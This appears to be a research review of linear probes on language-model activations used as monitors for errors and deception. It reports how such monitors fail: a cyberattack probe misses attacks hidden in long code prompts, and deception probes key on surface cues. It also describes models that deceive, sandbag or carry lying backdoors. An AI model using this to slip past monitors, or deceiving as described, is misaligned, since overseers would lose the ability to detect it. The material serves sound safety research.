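# Linear probes as monitors of confidence and deception in language models, and what a near-orthogonal readout implies

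## What a linear probe is and how a monitor is built from one

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activations to predict a property of what the network is processing. In a language model, the property may be grammatical, such as whether a word is a noun, or relevant to safety, such as whether an answer is likely to be wrong, whether a user wants help with a cyberattack, or whether the model is lying. Running a probe takes little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway. This makes probes attractive as monitors, which score requests or answers while the model runs and raise an alarm when the score is high. Kramár, Engels and colleagues report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that Google already uses such monitors to detect cyberattack requests to its Gemini models.

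Suppose a probe for lying scores 0.99 on its test set, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If an operator runs it as a monitor and an answer raises no alarm, the score alone is not enough to justify treating that answer as honest. That also depends on the threshold, on how closely the test set resembles real use, and even more on what the probe has learned to detect in the activations.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes for image classifiers and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. By 2019, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), researchers had used probes to build a rich catalogue of the information in model activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) then examined how much of a probe's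 accuracy reflects the model and how much reflects the probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviewed the accumulated objections to the method.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a vector of numbers for each token. That vector is the activation. In Llama-2-7B, a fairly small model from 2023, an activation has 4,096 numbers. Each layer reads the current vector, computes an update from it and from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds the update to what was there:

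h(next layer) = h + update

The running sum is called the residual stream, a description that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Because layers add to the sum, information from an early layer stays in it until a later layer cancels it. Later layers respond strongly to some directions in the residual stream and hardly at all to others, but a probe can pick up any direction that varies with the label, whether or not later layers respond to it. Much of the dispute about probes comes from this difference.

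### Fitting the probe

Building a probe starts with labelled examples, which for a deception probe might be a few hundred deceptive answers and a few hundred honest ones. An answer is deceptive if it is meant to create a belief that the model represents as false, so an honest mistake belongs with the honest answers. The researcher runs each text through the model, stores the activations at one layer, and decides which tokens' activations to use.

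Monitors differ in which layer they read and how they combine information across tokens. Kramár and colleagues use a layer from the middle of the model, and their simplest probe averages its score over all the tokens. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) studied GPT-4o at OpenAI and found that a layer about 75% of the way up the model worked roughly best. They also found that reading the last token worked better than taking the largest value of each activation across tokens.

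The probe is a weighted sum plus an offset:

score = w · h + b

A linear probe on an activation of d numbers has d + 1 parameters, or 4,097 for Llama-2-7B. The probe direction is the weight vector w scaled to length one.

There are several ways to find w and b. Logistic regression converts a score s into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) and adjusts w and b to minimise the average of −log p over the positive examples and −log(1 − p) over the negative ones. This problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio point out, so fitting cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. When the target is a quantity, such as a year or the model's confidence (the probability it gives its answer), ridge regression minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty, λ times the squared length of w. With λ at zero, this is ordinary least squares. The simplest method sets w to the average activation of the positive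 class minus that of the negative class, which requires no optimisation.

Suppose activations have two numbers instead of thousands, and the lies average (3, 2) while the honest answers average (1, 1). The difference of means is w = (2, 1). Setting the zero point halfway between the two averages, at (2, 1.5), gives b = −5.5. A new answer with activation (2.5, 1.5) then scores 2 × 2.5 + 1 × 1.5 − 5.5 = 1.0, which is on the lying side. Logistic regression would usually find a somewhat different w from the same data, because it also depends on how the examples scatter around their averages.

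The penalty in ridge regression can change where the probe points. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work this out along the principal axes of the activations, the axes on which the data vary without correlation. With n examples, the weight on each axis is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance along the axis + λ/n)

In an example with 100 data points and a target with variance 1, one activation axis has variance 1 and a real covariance of 0.5 with the target. A second axis has variance 0.0001 and a chance covariance of 0.001 with the target, which is a typical size for this axis in a sample this small. Least squares gives the first axis a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 10. Ridge regression with λ/n = 0.1 gives them weights of about 0.45 and 0.01. The least-squares probe still predicts well because the activations vary so little along the second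 axis that its large weight hardly affects the score. However, the probe's direction lies almost entirely along that axis, which has no real relationship with the target.

### From score to alarm

Besides the probe, a monitor needs a threshold and a rule for combining scores across tokens. The usual measure of how well the scores separate the classes is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. It does not depend on the threshold. If four lies score 3.1, 1.8, 0.6 and −0.4, and five honest answers score 1.0, −0.8, −1.5, −2.2 and −3.0, the lie scores higher in 18 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.90. A threshold of 0 catches three of the four lies (75% recall) and flags one of the five honest answers (a 20% false positive rate). Raising the threshold to 1.5 removes the false positive but cuts recall to 50%.

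If the scores of honest and deceptive answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.99 corresponds to a recall of about 83% at a false positive rate of 1%, or about 58% at a rate of 0.1%. If the monitor runs at the 1% rate and one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, then out of a million answers it flags about 830 of the 1,000 deceptive ones and nearly 10,000 honest ones. About one in 5,800 of the unflagged answers is deceptive, roughly a sixfold reduction in risk compared with all answers.

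If recall falls to 10% on some new kind of traffic while the false positive rate stays the same, one in 1,100 unflagged answers is deceptive, which is hardly better than having no monitor. The number of alarms drops only from about 10,800 to 10,100, so an operator watching the alarm count would probably not notice.

Kramár and colleagues found a failure of this kind when using probes to detect cyberattack requests. They chose the threshold on validation data by minimising a weighted error, with a weight of 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless security question that resembles an attack. They weighted ordinary traffic most heavily because attacks are rare and they wanted almost no ordinary users to trigger the monitor. The linear probe that averages over tokens missed 13.69% of attacks in short prompts, but 99.13% when the attack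 was inside a very long prompt full of code, a condition absent from both training and validation. The false positive rate would not have revealed the problem, since it was 0.5% on harmless long prompts, lower than the 1.05% on short ones.

Averaging is probably the cause, because a few dozen suspicious tokens barely change the mean of several hundred thousand. A linear probe that instead took the maximum of a running average missed only 1.73% of the long attacks, but it raised false alarms on 13.55% of harmless long prompts and 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues got better results with more elaborate probes, and better still when a second language model decided the cases with uncertain, mid-range scores.

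An ordinary test set would not have revealed this. Tillman and Mossing follow the common practice of fitting the probe on 80% of the labelled examples and testing it on the other 20%. They also kept each question in their factual dataset on one side of the split. This guards against a probe that has memorised individual examples, but the two parts still share their topics, their prompt format and the way the positive cases were produced. If every lie in the dataset follows an instruction to lie, a probe that detects the instruction will do as well on the 20% as on the 80%. The instruction is then a surface cue, a feature of the text that goes with the label in the data but is not the property of interest. Tillman and Mossing therefore added tests on data that differs from the training data in a chosen way, for instance fitting their content probes on English passages and testing them on other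 languages, though each such test covers only the difference that someone thought to check.

### Three claims behind one score

Reports of a successful probe often conflate three claims that need different tests. The first is that the property is readable, meaning that a probe can recover it from the activations. The second is that the probe detects this property rather than something correlated with it. The third is that the model uses the information the probe recovers.

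Accuracy on unseen examples is evidence of readability only when compared with a baseline, because a classifier given thousands of numbers can succeed at many tasks. Alain and Bengio saw the error of their probes on handwritten digits fall from 8% to 2% across the layers of an untrained network. For a baseline, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word occurred, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising words. A linear probe on the language model ELMo reached 97.2% accuracy on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones. They call the difference, 26.0 points, selectivity. A small neural network used as the probe reached 97.3% and 92.8%, and its lower selectivity of 4.5 points is an argument for keeping probes linear.

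Random labels of that kind do not show whether a probe for lying relies on a surface cue. Testing that requires varying only the cue or only the property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. To test for this, the paper shuffles the labels among states at the same position and fits control probes to the shuffled labels. The real probes beat these controls by 0.284 AUROC on average in one model and 0.263 in another, so they use information beyond position.

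The same worry applies to probes for error. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) fitted probes to predict how badly a model will do on the next token, then controlled statistically for the model's output confidence and the size of the activation. In GPT-2, the controls reduced the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, they removed 60.3% of the signal on average. The probes were mostly measuring confidence, which can be calculated from the output probabilities without a probe.

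None of these tests changes the model's computation, so they cannot show whether the model uses what the probe reads. Belinkov considers this the main limitation of the method. He describes work in which researchers trained models on data where a linguistic property never varied, so it was useless for the task. Probes could sometimes still predict the property.

To test whether a model uses the information a probe reads, researchers alter the activation while the model runs and see whether the output changes. Ablation removes the activation's component along a direction. If u is the probe direction, the new activation is h − (u · h)u. In the toy case above, (2.5, 1.5) becomes (−0.1, 0.2), which scores −5.5, as does every other activation after ablation. Since the original probe must give the same score to every ablated activation, its failure is not evidence that the information is gone.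 *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) therefore fits a new decoder after removing a plane of directions, to measure how much remains readable outside it. Steering instead adds a multiple of the direction, giving h + αu. Almost any large enough change will disturb a model, so *Lagged Coupling* (2026) counts a quantity as causal only if an edit along the reading direction shifts the answer score more than matched control edits do. A small set of directions that passes such tests for some task is called a used subspace.

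The results are mixed. Belinkov reports one study in which edits guided by a probe improved a model's handling of subject-verb agreement, and another, by Elazar and colleagues, in which removing properties that probes could read well did not always harm the model's predictions much.

Emneby and colleagues fitted probes for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, then took the component along the probe direction from one person's activation and put it into another's. This should move the predicted decade towards the first person's. With a least-squares probe, the squared error after the swap was 13.7, the same as without it. A ridge probe whose penalty was chosen for the effect of the swap reduced the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 achieved by a direction trained directly on the swaps. Testing on unseen people would have hinted at the problem in this model, since the least-squares probe predicted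 much worse on them. A similar test would not have helped in a toy transformer, where least squares predicted unseen sequences about ten times more accurately than ridge, but steering along its directions still had almost no effect.

The result covers probes for continuous quantities, but most monitors use logistic regression, for which Emneby and colleagues offer no proof. Nor does the result imply that a probe's readings are inaccurate, since the toy model's least-squares probe recovered its target almost perfectly from directions that the model did not use. The near-perpendicular readouts of 2026, about 88 degrees in one experiment on calendar questions, also concern which directions a model uses. Answering the operator's question about silence requires a further argument.

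## How well probes detect confidence and error

Papers on probes use "confidence" and "uncertainty" for at least four quantities, and a probe that predicts one of them well can be useless for another. Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney".

The probability of the chosen token is what the model's output layer assigned to "Sydney", perhaps 0.8. Correctness is whether the answer is right, and "Sydney" is wrong however probable it was. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question several times. If eight of ten samples mean Sydney and two mean Canberra, however they are worded, it is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, or about 0.50. If all ten mean Sydney, it is zero. The wording can also sound more or less certain, as in "It's Sydney" or "I think it may be Sydney", and the model can give a number for its confidence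 if asked.

An operator who wants to treat unflagged answers as correct needs a probe for correctness. The other quantities help only to the extent that errors tend to come with low probability, varying answers or hedged wording, so they all miss a misconception that the model repeats firmly every time. Semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024 to estimate semantic entropy without repeated sampling, miss it too. Cho, Wu and colleagues point out in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) that these probes measure uncertainty rather than correctness.

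### What a probe adds to output confidence

Language models already compute token probabilities, so a probe is worth running only if it detects errors that those probabilities miss. Carmichael tested this most directly by controlling for output confidence, which removed 60.3% of the raw probe signal on average.

The probes predict the model's loss on each token of Wikipedia text. The loss is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Carmichael ranks the tokens by probe score, by loss, by the highest probability in the model's output and by the length of the activation vector. A regression then predicts the score ranks and the loss ranks from the other two rankings, and the partial correlation is the correlation between the errors of these two predictions. It is positive if, among tokens on which the model was equally confident, those with higher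 probe scores tend to have higher loss.

This control removed between 43.8% and 75.8% of the signal across the 14 models. GPT-2 lost a relatively small share, with a correlation of 0.289 remaining. The highest probability is only one feature of the output, however. When Carmichael added the entropy of the whole output distribution as a control, GPT-2's correlation fell to 0.211. Another control added a small neural network that predicts the loss from the final layer's activations, which left a correlation of 0.140. A middle layer of GPT-2 therefore holds some information about errors that these controls do not capture, but much less than the raw correlation suggests.

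How much survives varies greatly between models. The table shows some of the results and the number of attention heads, which are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens.

| Model | Layers | Heads | Correlation left after the confidence control | Left after the final-layer control too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 32 | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 24 | 0.091 | 0.031 |
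| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 0.093 | −0.002 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 0.313 | 0.156 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 | 0.088 |

Carmichael treats scores up to 0.15 as no usable signal, because random probes and probes with too little training data score in that range. By this standard, only the smallest of the three Llama models has a usable signal. These models differ in training as well as size, so comparing them cannot establish the cause. The Pythia models are a better test because they share a training recipe. Among them, the signal is missing at 410M and 1.4B parameters, and in a second 1.4B model trained on deduplicated data (0.100), while the six other sizes score between 0.208 and 0.382. The 1B model has a usable signal even though it lies between the two sizes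 that lack one, so size alone does not explain the loss. More flexible, nonlinear probes did not recover the signal in the models where it was missing.

Training checkpoints show that the 1.4B model had the signal early. After 256 steps it scored 0.297, close to the 1B model's 0.315. Both then dropped below the threshold around step 16,000. The 1B model recovered, but the 1.4B model ended at 0.106 even though it became the better predictor of text.

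Carmichael concludes that architecture determines whether the signal survives training, but three collapsed runs can't establish that. All three have 24 layers and 16 heads, and no other Pythia model has that number of layers or that number of heads. The suite therefore cannot separate the effect of layer count from that of head count, or rule out something else these runs share. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B match each other in layer count, head count and activation size, yet only one of them keeps the signal. Carmichael accepts that the training recipe matters too.

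When token probabilities are already monitored, the practical measure of a probe is how many extra errors it catches. Carmichael counts a token as an error if its loss is above the median, has the probe and the confidence monitor each flag 20% of tokens, and counts the errors that only the probe flags. In GPT-2, these are 14.9% of all errors. Flagging 20% of tokens at random would catch 13.0% of all errors that the confidence monitor misses, so the probe beats chance by 1.9 percentage points. When each monitor flags 10% of tokens, the gain over chance is 2.7 points.

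The same random baseline matters for Carmichael's main result on question answering, that a probe trained on Wikipedia text catches about one in eight errors that confidence misses. The figure is between 10.9% and 13.4% in seven of nine combinations of model and task. If the confidence monitor catches a share c of the errors, flagging 20% of answers at random would catch a further 0.2 × (1 − c), which is in the same range when c is between 33% and 46%. Carmichael did not calculate this baseline for these tasks, so the figures do not show that the probe does better than random flagging. On a set of fluent falsehoods, where a second monitor would be most useful, the probe was close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.499, 0.568 and 0.556 in three models.

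Token loss is a narrow target, and results could differ for whole answers. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured how much AUROC changed when they added the score of a linear probe on hidden states (activations) to a much stronger baseline. The baseline combines classifiers based on the answer itself, its form, its text, the prompt, and a set of signals that includes token scores and agreement between repeated samples.

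In one task, models had to name the catalogue identifier of a hacking technique or software weakness, and an answer was wrong if the identifier did not exist. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.944 alone, but the baseline had 0.989, and adding the probe raised that by only 0.0016. In Llama 3.1 8B the gain was 0.0040. The baseline's score may be inflated because the same identifiers can occur in training and test data, which lets a classifier partly memorise which ones are fake. The identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983.

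The probes added more on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. For Qwen, the baseline scored 0.820, the probe 0.829 and the two together 0.849. For Llama, adding the probe raised the baseline's score by 0.060, or by 0.039 when the baseline also included the full text of the model's response. A probe can therefore be worth adding even when it is no better than the output signals, if it makes different mistakes.

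In Li and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 8B, one of Carmichael's collapsed models, gained more from its hidden states than Qwen2.5-7B, which has a healthy signal of 0.255 by Carmichael's measure. Li and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that a model can lose the signal for token loss and still have one for wrong answers.

### Probes for correct answers

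Cho and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Their best correctness probe reached an AUROC of 0.97 on Llama 3.2 3B, another of the collapsed models. Across 11 models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 14 billion, AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. The probes were trained on labels for right and wrong answers, and "confidence" in the paper's title means the model's internal representation of correctness.

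The main dataset was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. Cho and colleagues gave the model a question together with a ready-made answer and read the activation at the last token. They put all the answers to a question in the same set, either training or test.

One way to test how many directions the signal occupies is to project the activations onto the few directions along which they vary most strongly with the label, then fit a probe to the projections. For every model, the probe did best with between two and eight directions and worse with more. On GPT-2, its score fell from 0.76 with three directions to 0.62 with 32, because the extra directions gave it more noise to fit.

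Within this small space, a slight variant of the difference-of-means probe scored within 0.02 AUROC of logistic regression. It averages the activations of correct and incorrect answers separately, then assigns a new answer to the nearer average. It also needs few labels. On GPT-2, it scored 0.60 with five labelled examples, 0.69 with 25, and 0.76 with 100. The score with 25 examples is 90% of the score with all the data, but that percentage overstates the probe's performance because chance is 0.5.

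Cho and colleagues checked some simple alternative explanations. A probe given only the answer's length scored 0.54, and the correctness probe still scored 0.926 on paraphrased answers that were not in its training data. Steering along the probe's direction also changed how often the models answered wrongly.

Probes scored much higher than output signals on TruthfulQA. One output signal is P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether an answer is true. In the four models that Cho and colleagues compared, P(True), token entropy and semantic entropy scored between 0.44 and 0.64, and the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.94. On three ordinary question sets, however, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 for Qwen2-7B, about as well as the nearest-average rule. The probe was much better only where the model tends to believe the wrong answer, so a TruthfulQA score is weak evidence of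 the probe's value on ordinary questions.

These tests also differ from real use because the model did not write the answers. A probe may detect wrong answers that someone supplies but miss the model's own mistakes, because the model's activations then also reflect the process that led to the mistake. Cho and colleagues leave open whether this happens.

### Moving to a new dataset

Probes trained only on TruthfulQA did poorly on other datasets. On three that covered science questions, commonsense questions and factual claims, their average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. On HaluEval, a dataset of hallucinated answers, they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, so they tended to rank wrong answers as more correct than right ones. Probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, and their direction was almost perpendicular to the TruthfulQA direction (a cosine of 0.08, or about 85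 degrees).

Cho and colleagues infer that each dataset contains a signal for correctness, but in a different direction. Training on several datasets and testing on a held-out one raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models, but the GPT-2 models stayed at 0.56 or below. Probes might also fail on a new dataset because they learned something other than correctness. For example, a probe trained on TruthfulQA might learn to recognise popular misconceptions, which would help little on a science quiz. Controlling for length and paraphrasing the answers would not reveal this, and training on several datasets would help whichever explanation is right.

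Probes also transfer poorly on datasets other than TruthfulQA. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes and tested them on data increasingly unlike their training data. Their score measures how much discarding the most uncertain answers first improves the quality of the rest. A perfect ordering scores 1 and a random one 0.

For short answers by Llama 3.1 8B, a small neural network probe reading a middle layer scored 0.63 when tested on data like its training data. Its score fell to 0.46 when it was trained on a range of other datasets, and to 0.32 when it was trained on a single dataset for a different task. The probability of the whole answer, which requires no training, scored 0.57 in every case. When the training and test data differed, only one of the eleven methods compared did better, scoring 0.59, and it also uses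 the answer's probability. On long answers, training on other datasets lowered the probe's score from 0.32 to 0.12 or less, but the answer's probability did no better than chance.

Part of the fall depends on how answers are judged. In the comparison above, Stacey and colleagues used an automatic score for factual consistency. When a language model judged the answers instead, the probe trained on a different task scored 0.45 rather than 0.32. New probes fitted to the new data still worked reasonably well, which is consistent with Cho and colleagues' view that the information is present but the old probe decodes it incorrectly.

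Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, tested probes on seven datasets. Linear probes on raw activations were hard to beat on familiar data, and 128 to 256 labelled examples gave most of the benefit. On a different task, these probes lost much of their lead, and probes on some simpler features, such as the few highest output probabilities, kept more of their accuracy. More complex probes generally transferred worse. Labels from a language model judge produced better probes than labels based on word overlap with a reference answer.

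A probe can transfer well from one task to another but poorly in the reverse direction, so testing only one direction can mislead. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) trained probes to predict the outcome of a model's check on its own answer. Probes trained on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, scored 0.934 on trivia questions, close to the 0.986 of probes trained on trivia. Probes trained on trivia scored only 0.587 on MNLI, compared with 0.868 for probes trained on MNLI itself.

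An operator whose traffic differs from the probe's labelled data may therefore do better with the probability the model assigns to its answer. That probability is a poor guide when the model is confident in a misconception, which is where a probe helps most, so running both may be worthwhile if the operator can label some examples from real use.

### Calibration

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. An operator who wants to read a score as a probability also needs it to be calibrated, so that answers scored at 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. A common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers into bins by score and averages the gap between each bin's average score and its share of right answers, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. If 70 of 100 answers scored at 0.9 are right, and 40 of another 100 scored at 0.4 are right, the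 gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.1. A second measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), which is 0.245 in this example. ECE alone can be misleading, because a monitor that scores every answer at the average accuracy has an ECE of zero but cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, compared probes with stated confidence in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict world events. The model's stated probabilities were too high. It was right 70% of the time when it stated 0.93, and 44% of the time when it stated 0.75. A probe reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.093 to 0.044. The probe used averaged products of projected activations, which capture how the activations vary together across tokens, so it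 was not a plain linear probe.

The two signals ranked forecasts almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated probability. Rescaling a score does not change its AUROC, so a simple correction to the stated probabilities might have given the same benefit. Sarfati and colleagues trained the probe on thousands of forecasts with known outcomes but used the stated probabilities uncorrected, which gives the probe an advantage unrelated to what it reads.

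Plain linear probes also did well in this comparison. In GLM-4.7-Flash, a linear probe on the average activation had an expected calibration error of 0.054, against 0.287 for stated confidence. The probe also ranked answers better, scoring 0.768 against 0.669. This difference was no longer clear when Sarfati and colleagues excluded cases in which the reasoning already revealed the answer.

Probes and output signals perform more similarly when both are fitted to labelled examples. In a test on competition mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues corrected the stated confidence of a model already trained for calibration. The corrected confidence had an ECE of 0.125, against 0.143 for the probe, but the probe was still better at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) applied Platt scaling, which fits a logistic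 curve from scores to probabilities, to both kinds of signal. Before scaling, a linear probe had an ECE of 0.141, better than most of the output signals. Scaling reduced the probe's ECE to 0.072, but the output signals then generally had lower ECEs. The linear probe remained slightly ahead on Brier score, at 0.184 against 0.187 for the best output signal.

Researchers disagree on whether linear probes are better calibrated than more complex ones. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes were better calibrated in every domain it tested, with 600 training examples per domain, and attributed the difference to overfitting. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a small neural network had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than a linear probe both before and after scaling.

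Calibration would let an operator estimate how many errors a monitor misses. If 10,000 unflagged answers have an average predicted error rate of 3%, about 300 of them should be wrong. This estimate is reliable only while the traffic resembles the data used for fitting. On questions drawn from Al Jazeera's news coverage, the forecasting probe's ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.140, which was still better than the stated probabilities' 0.178. With that much calibration error, an estimate of 300 errors could be far off.

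### Why a confidence probe is not a lie detector

Even a well-calibrated probe for correctness does not measure deception, because honest models make mistakes and deceptive models can mislead with true statements. Suppose a set of answers contains 1,000 honest errors and 10 lies, all of them false, and a monitor flags 80% of each. Only eight of the 808 false answers it flags are lies. An alarm is therefore very weak evidence of deception, and the monitor might miss a misleading answer that is literally true.

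Token probability is an even weaker guide, because a model can lie fluently. Wording is the easiest signal for a liar to control. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) studied deception through models' confidence reports and used probes only in a supplementary analysis. They asked models to rate how likely each answer was to be true ("belief") and how firmly they could defend it ("commitment"). When they told Qwen3-32B to give a false answer and report the highest confidence it could justify, its deceptive answers to one set of questions averaged 0.850 for commitment and 0.054 for belief. If they had asked only how confident the model was, it could have reported either number.

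Low reported belief was a fairly good sign of deception when nobody had asked the model to lie. On two benchmarks that put models under pressure or gave them conflicting motives, it separated deceptive answers from others with AUROCs of 0.884 and 0.864 for Qwen and 0.716 and 0.825 for GLM-4.7-Flash. Low commitment did worse for Qwen, at 0.732 and 0.723, and token probability generally did worse than belief for both models. The highest score, 0.99, comes from pooling answers given under different instructions, so it may partly reflect differences in the instructions.

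It is less clear whether these scores measure deception itself. Another language model labeled each answer after reading it and its reasoning, and was instructed not to label an answer deceptive if it matched the reference, unless there was separate evidence of an attempt to mislead. Most of the answers labeled deceptive were therefore probably also wrong, so a probe that detected only errors would have separated many of them from the rest. Distinguishing deception from error would require comparing lies only with honest errors.

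Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name, appeared. Two of these models rated their false answers as likely to be true, with average belief scores of 0.844 and 0.866. In one of them, a version of Qwen2.5-72B, belief, commitment and token probability all scored between 0.45 and 0.56 at distinguishing false answers from correct ones. Confidence reports cannot show whether training changed what the model represents as true or only what it reports. If it changed what the model represents as true, the false answers are honest errors by the definition used here.

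## How well probes detect deception

One reason to use deception probes is that a monitor that reads only a model's output may miss deception, because a model that deceives well writes what an honest model would write. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues that monitoring outputs has structural limits and that methods using a model's internal representations are more promising. On this view, developers who cannot detect deception reliably cannot trust a safety evaluation to reflect how a model is disposed to behave.

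*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) used a test set called AI Liar, which has 27 scenarios, each with an honest and a deceptive version. In one scenario, a sales assistant tells a customer who is allergic to cotton that a T-shirt is made of polyester. According to the system prompt, which holds the instructions a model receives before the conversation, the shirt is not cotton in the honest version and is cotton in the deceptive version. The reply is word for word the same in both, so nobody could tell them apart from the reply alone. Across the set, a probe reading the activations on the reply separated the honest and deceptive versions with an AUROC of 0.992.

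However, the probe may be detecting pressure to sell rather than deceit. The deceptive prompt also says that the assistant badly needs a high reward and will get it by selling the shirt, so a probe for that pressure would separate this pair too. A second language model could simply check the reply against the system prompt.

The probe would still need far less compute. Bajwa and Poesio cite a probe by McKenzie and colleagues that flagged high-stakes conversations about as well as fine-tuned language models did, with up to a million times less compute. That is little enough for an operator to score every response.

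### The original strategic-deception probe

Much of the later work copies or tests a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research described in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). The probe reads layer 22 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Its training examples come in pairs, with a system prompt that describes the assistant as honest in one and deceptive in the other. The user then asks for a fact, and the reply is the beginning of a true statement, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The reply stops early enough that the model could still finish it truthfully or falsely.

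The paper argues that the difference in activations should represent the model's intent to finish the sentence deceptively, because the reply is identical in both members of a pair. But the wording of the system prompt also affects those activations and is a surface cue, so tests without that cue are more informative than tests on held-out pairs.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ran several such tests. In one, the model plays a trading bot that can trade on an insider tip against company policy, and its manager then asks whether it had inside information. Another tests for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. In a third, called Roleplaying, the model plays a character with a reason to lie, such as a student who needs an extension and has no good excuse. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.964 on Roleplaying.

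They also reported recall of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, could replicate this figure only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The method as described averages the token scores within each response and sets the threshold so that 1% of the calibration responses exceed it. The code instead pooled the token scores from all the responses and set the threshold at their 99th percentile. With the threshold set as described, recall fell to 73.2%, although the probe and its AUROC were unchanged. The drop implies that the original threshold was too low and flagged more than 1% of the calibration responses.

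A false positive rate also depends on which honest responses are used to measure it. Ordinary chat is easy to distinguish from a scene about insider trading, whether or not anyone in the scene is lying, so a probe that only recognised tempting situations would score very well on that comparison. Honest answers given in the same situations are a harder test. According to Bajwa and Poesio, logistic regression separated deceptive responses from unrelated transcripts better than the original paper's other methods, but all the methods performed about equally at separating deceptive responses from honest ones.

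### Five ways of fitting the probe

Bajwa and Poesio fitted five probes to the same kind of training pairs, using layer 12 of 32 in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two probes use the difference between the class averages and three use logistic regression. Some read only the last token, some average over the reply, and one learns how much weight to give each token.

| Probe | AUROC, held-out pairs | AUROC, AI Liar | AUROC, Roleplaying | Recall on Roleplaying at 1% false positives |
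|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.669 | 1.1% |
| Difference of means, averaged | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.654 | 1.6% |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.996 | 0.818 | 0.554 | 1.1% |
| Logistic regression, averaged | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.706 | 7.8% |
| Logistic regression, learned weights | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.657 | 4.9% |

Flagging responses at random would give 1% recall in the last column, so three of the five probes are close to useless there. The first column gives almost no indication of this. The AI Liar results don't show it either, probably because AI Liar resembles the training data, in that only the system prompt differs between the honest and deceptive versions. In Roleplaying, the prompt is the same and the answers differ, so a probe that had learned to recognise deceptive-sounding prompts could not separate the honest answers from the deceptive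 ones.

The original probe scored 0.964 on the same Roleplaying set, and Bajwa and Poesio think model size is the most likely reason for the gap of 0.26. Cooney and colleagues provide some support for this. They tested four kinds of lie detector on 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, and all four did better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie. But size may explain only a little of the gap. When McKenzie and colleagues fitted one high-stakes probe to models of 8, 27 and 70 billion parameters, it scored 0.887, 0.913 and 0.916, a gain of only 0.03, though that probe detected a different behaviour.

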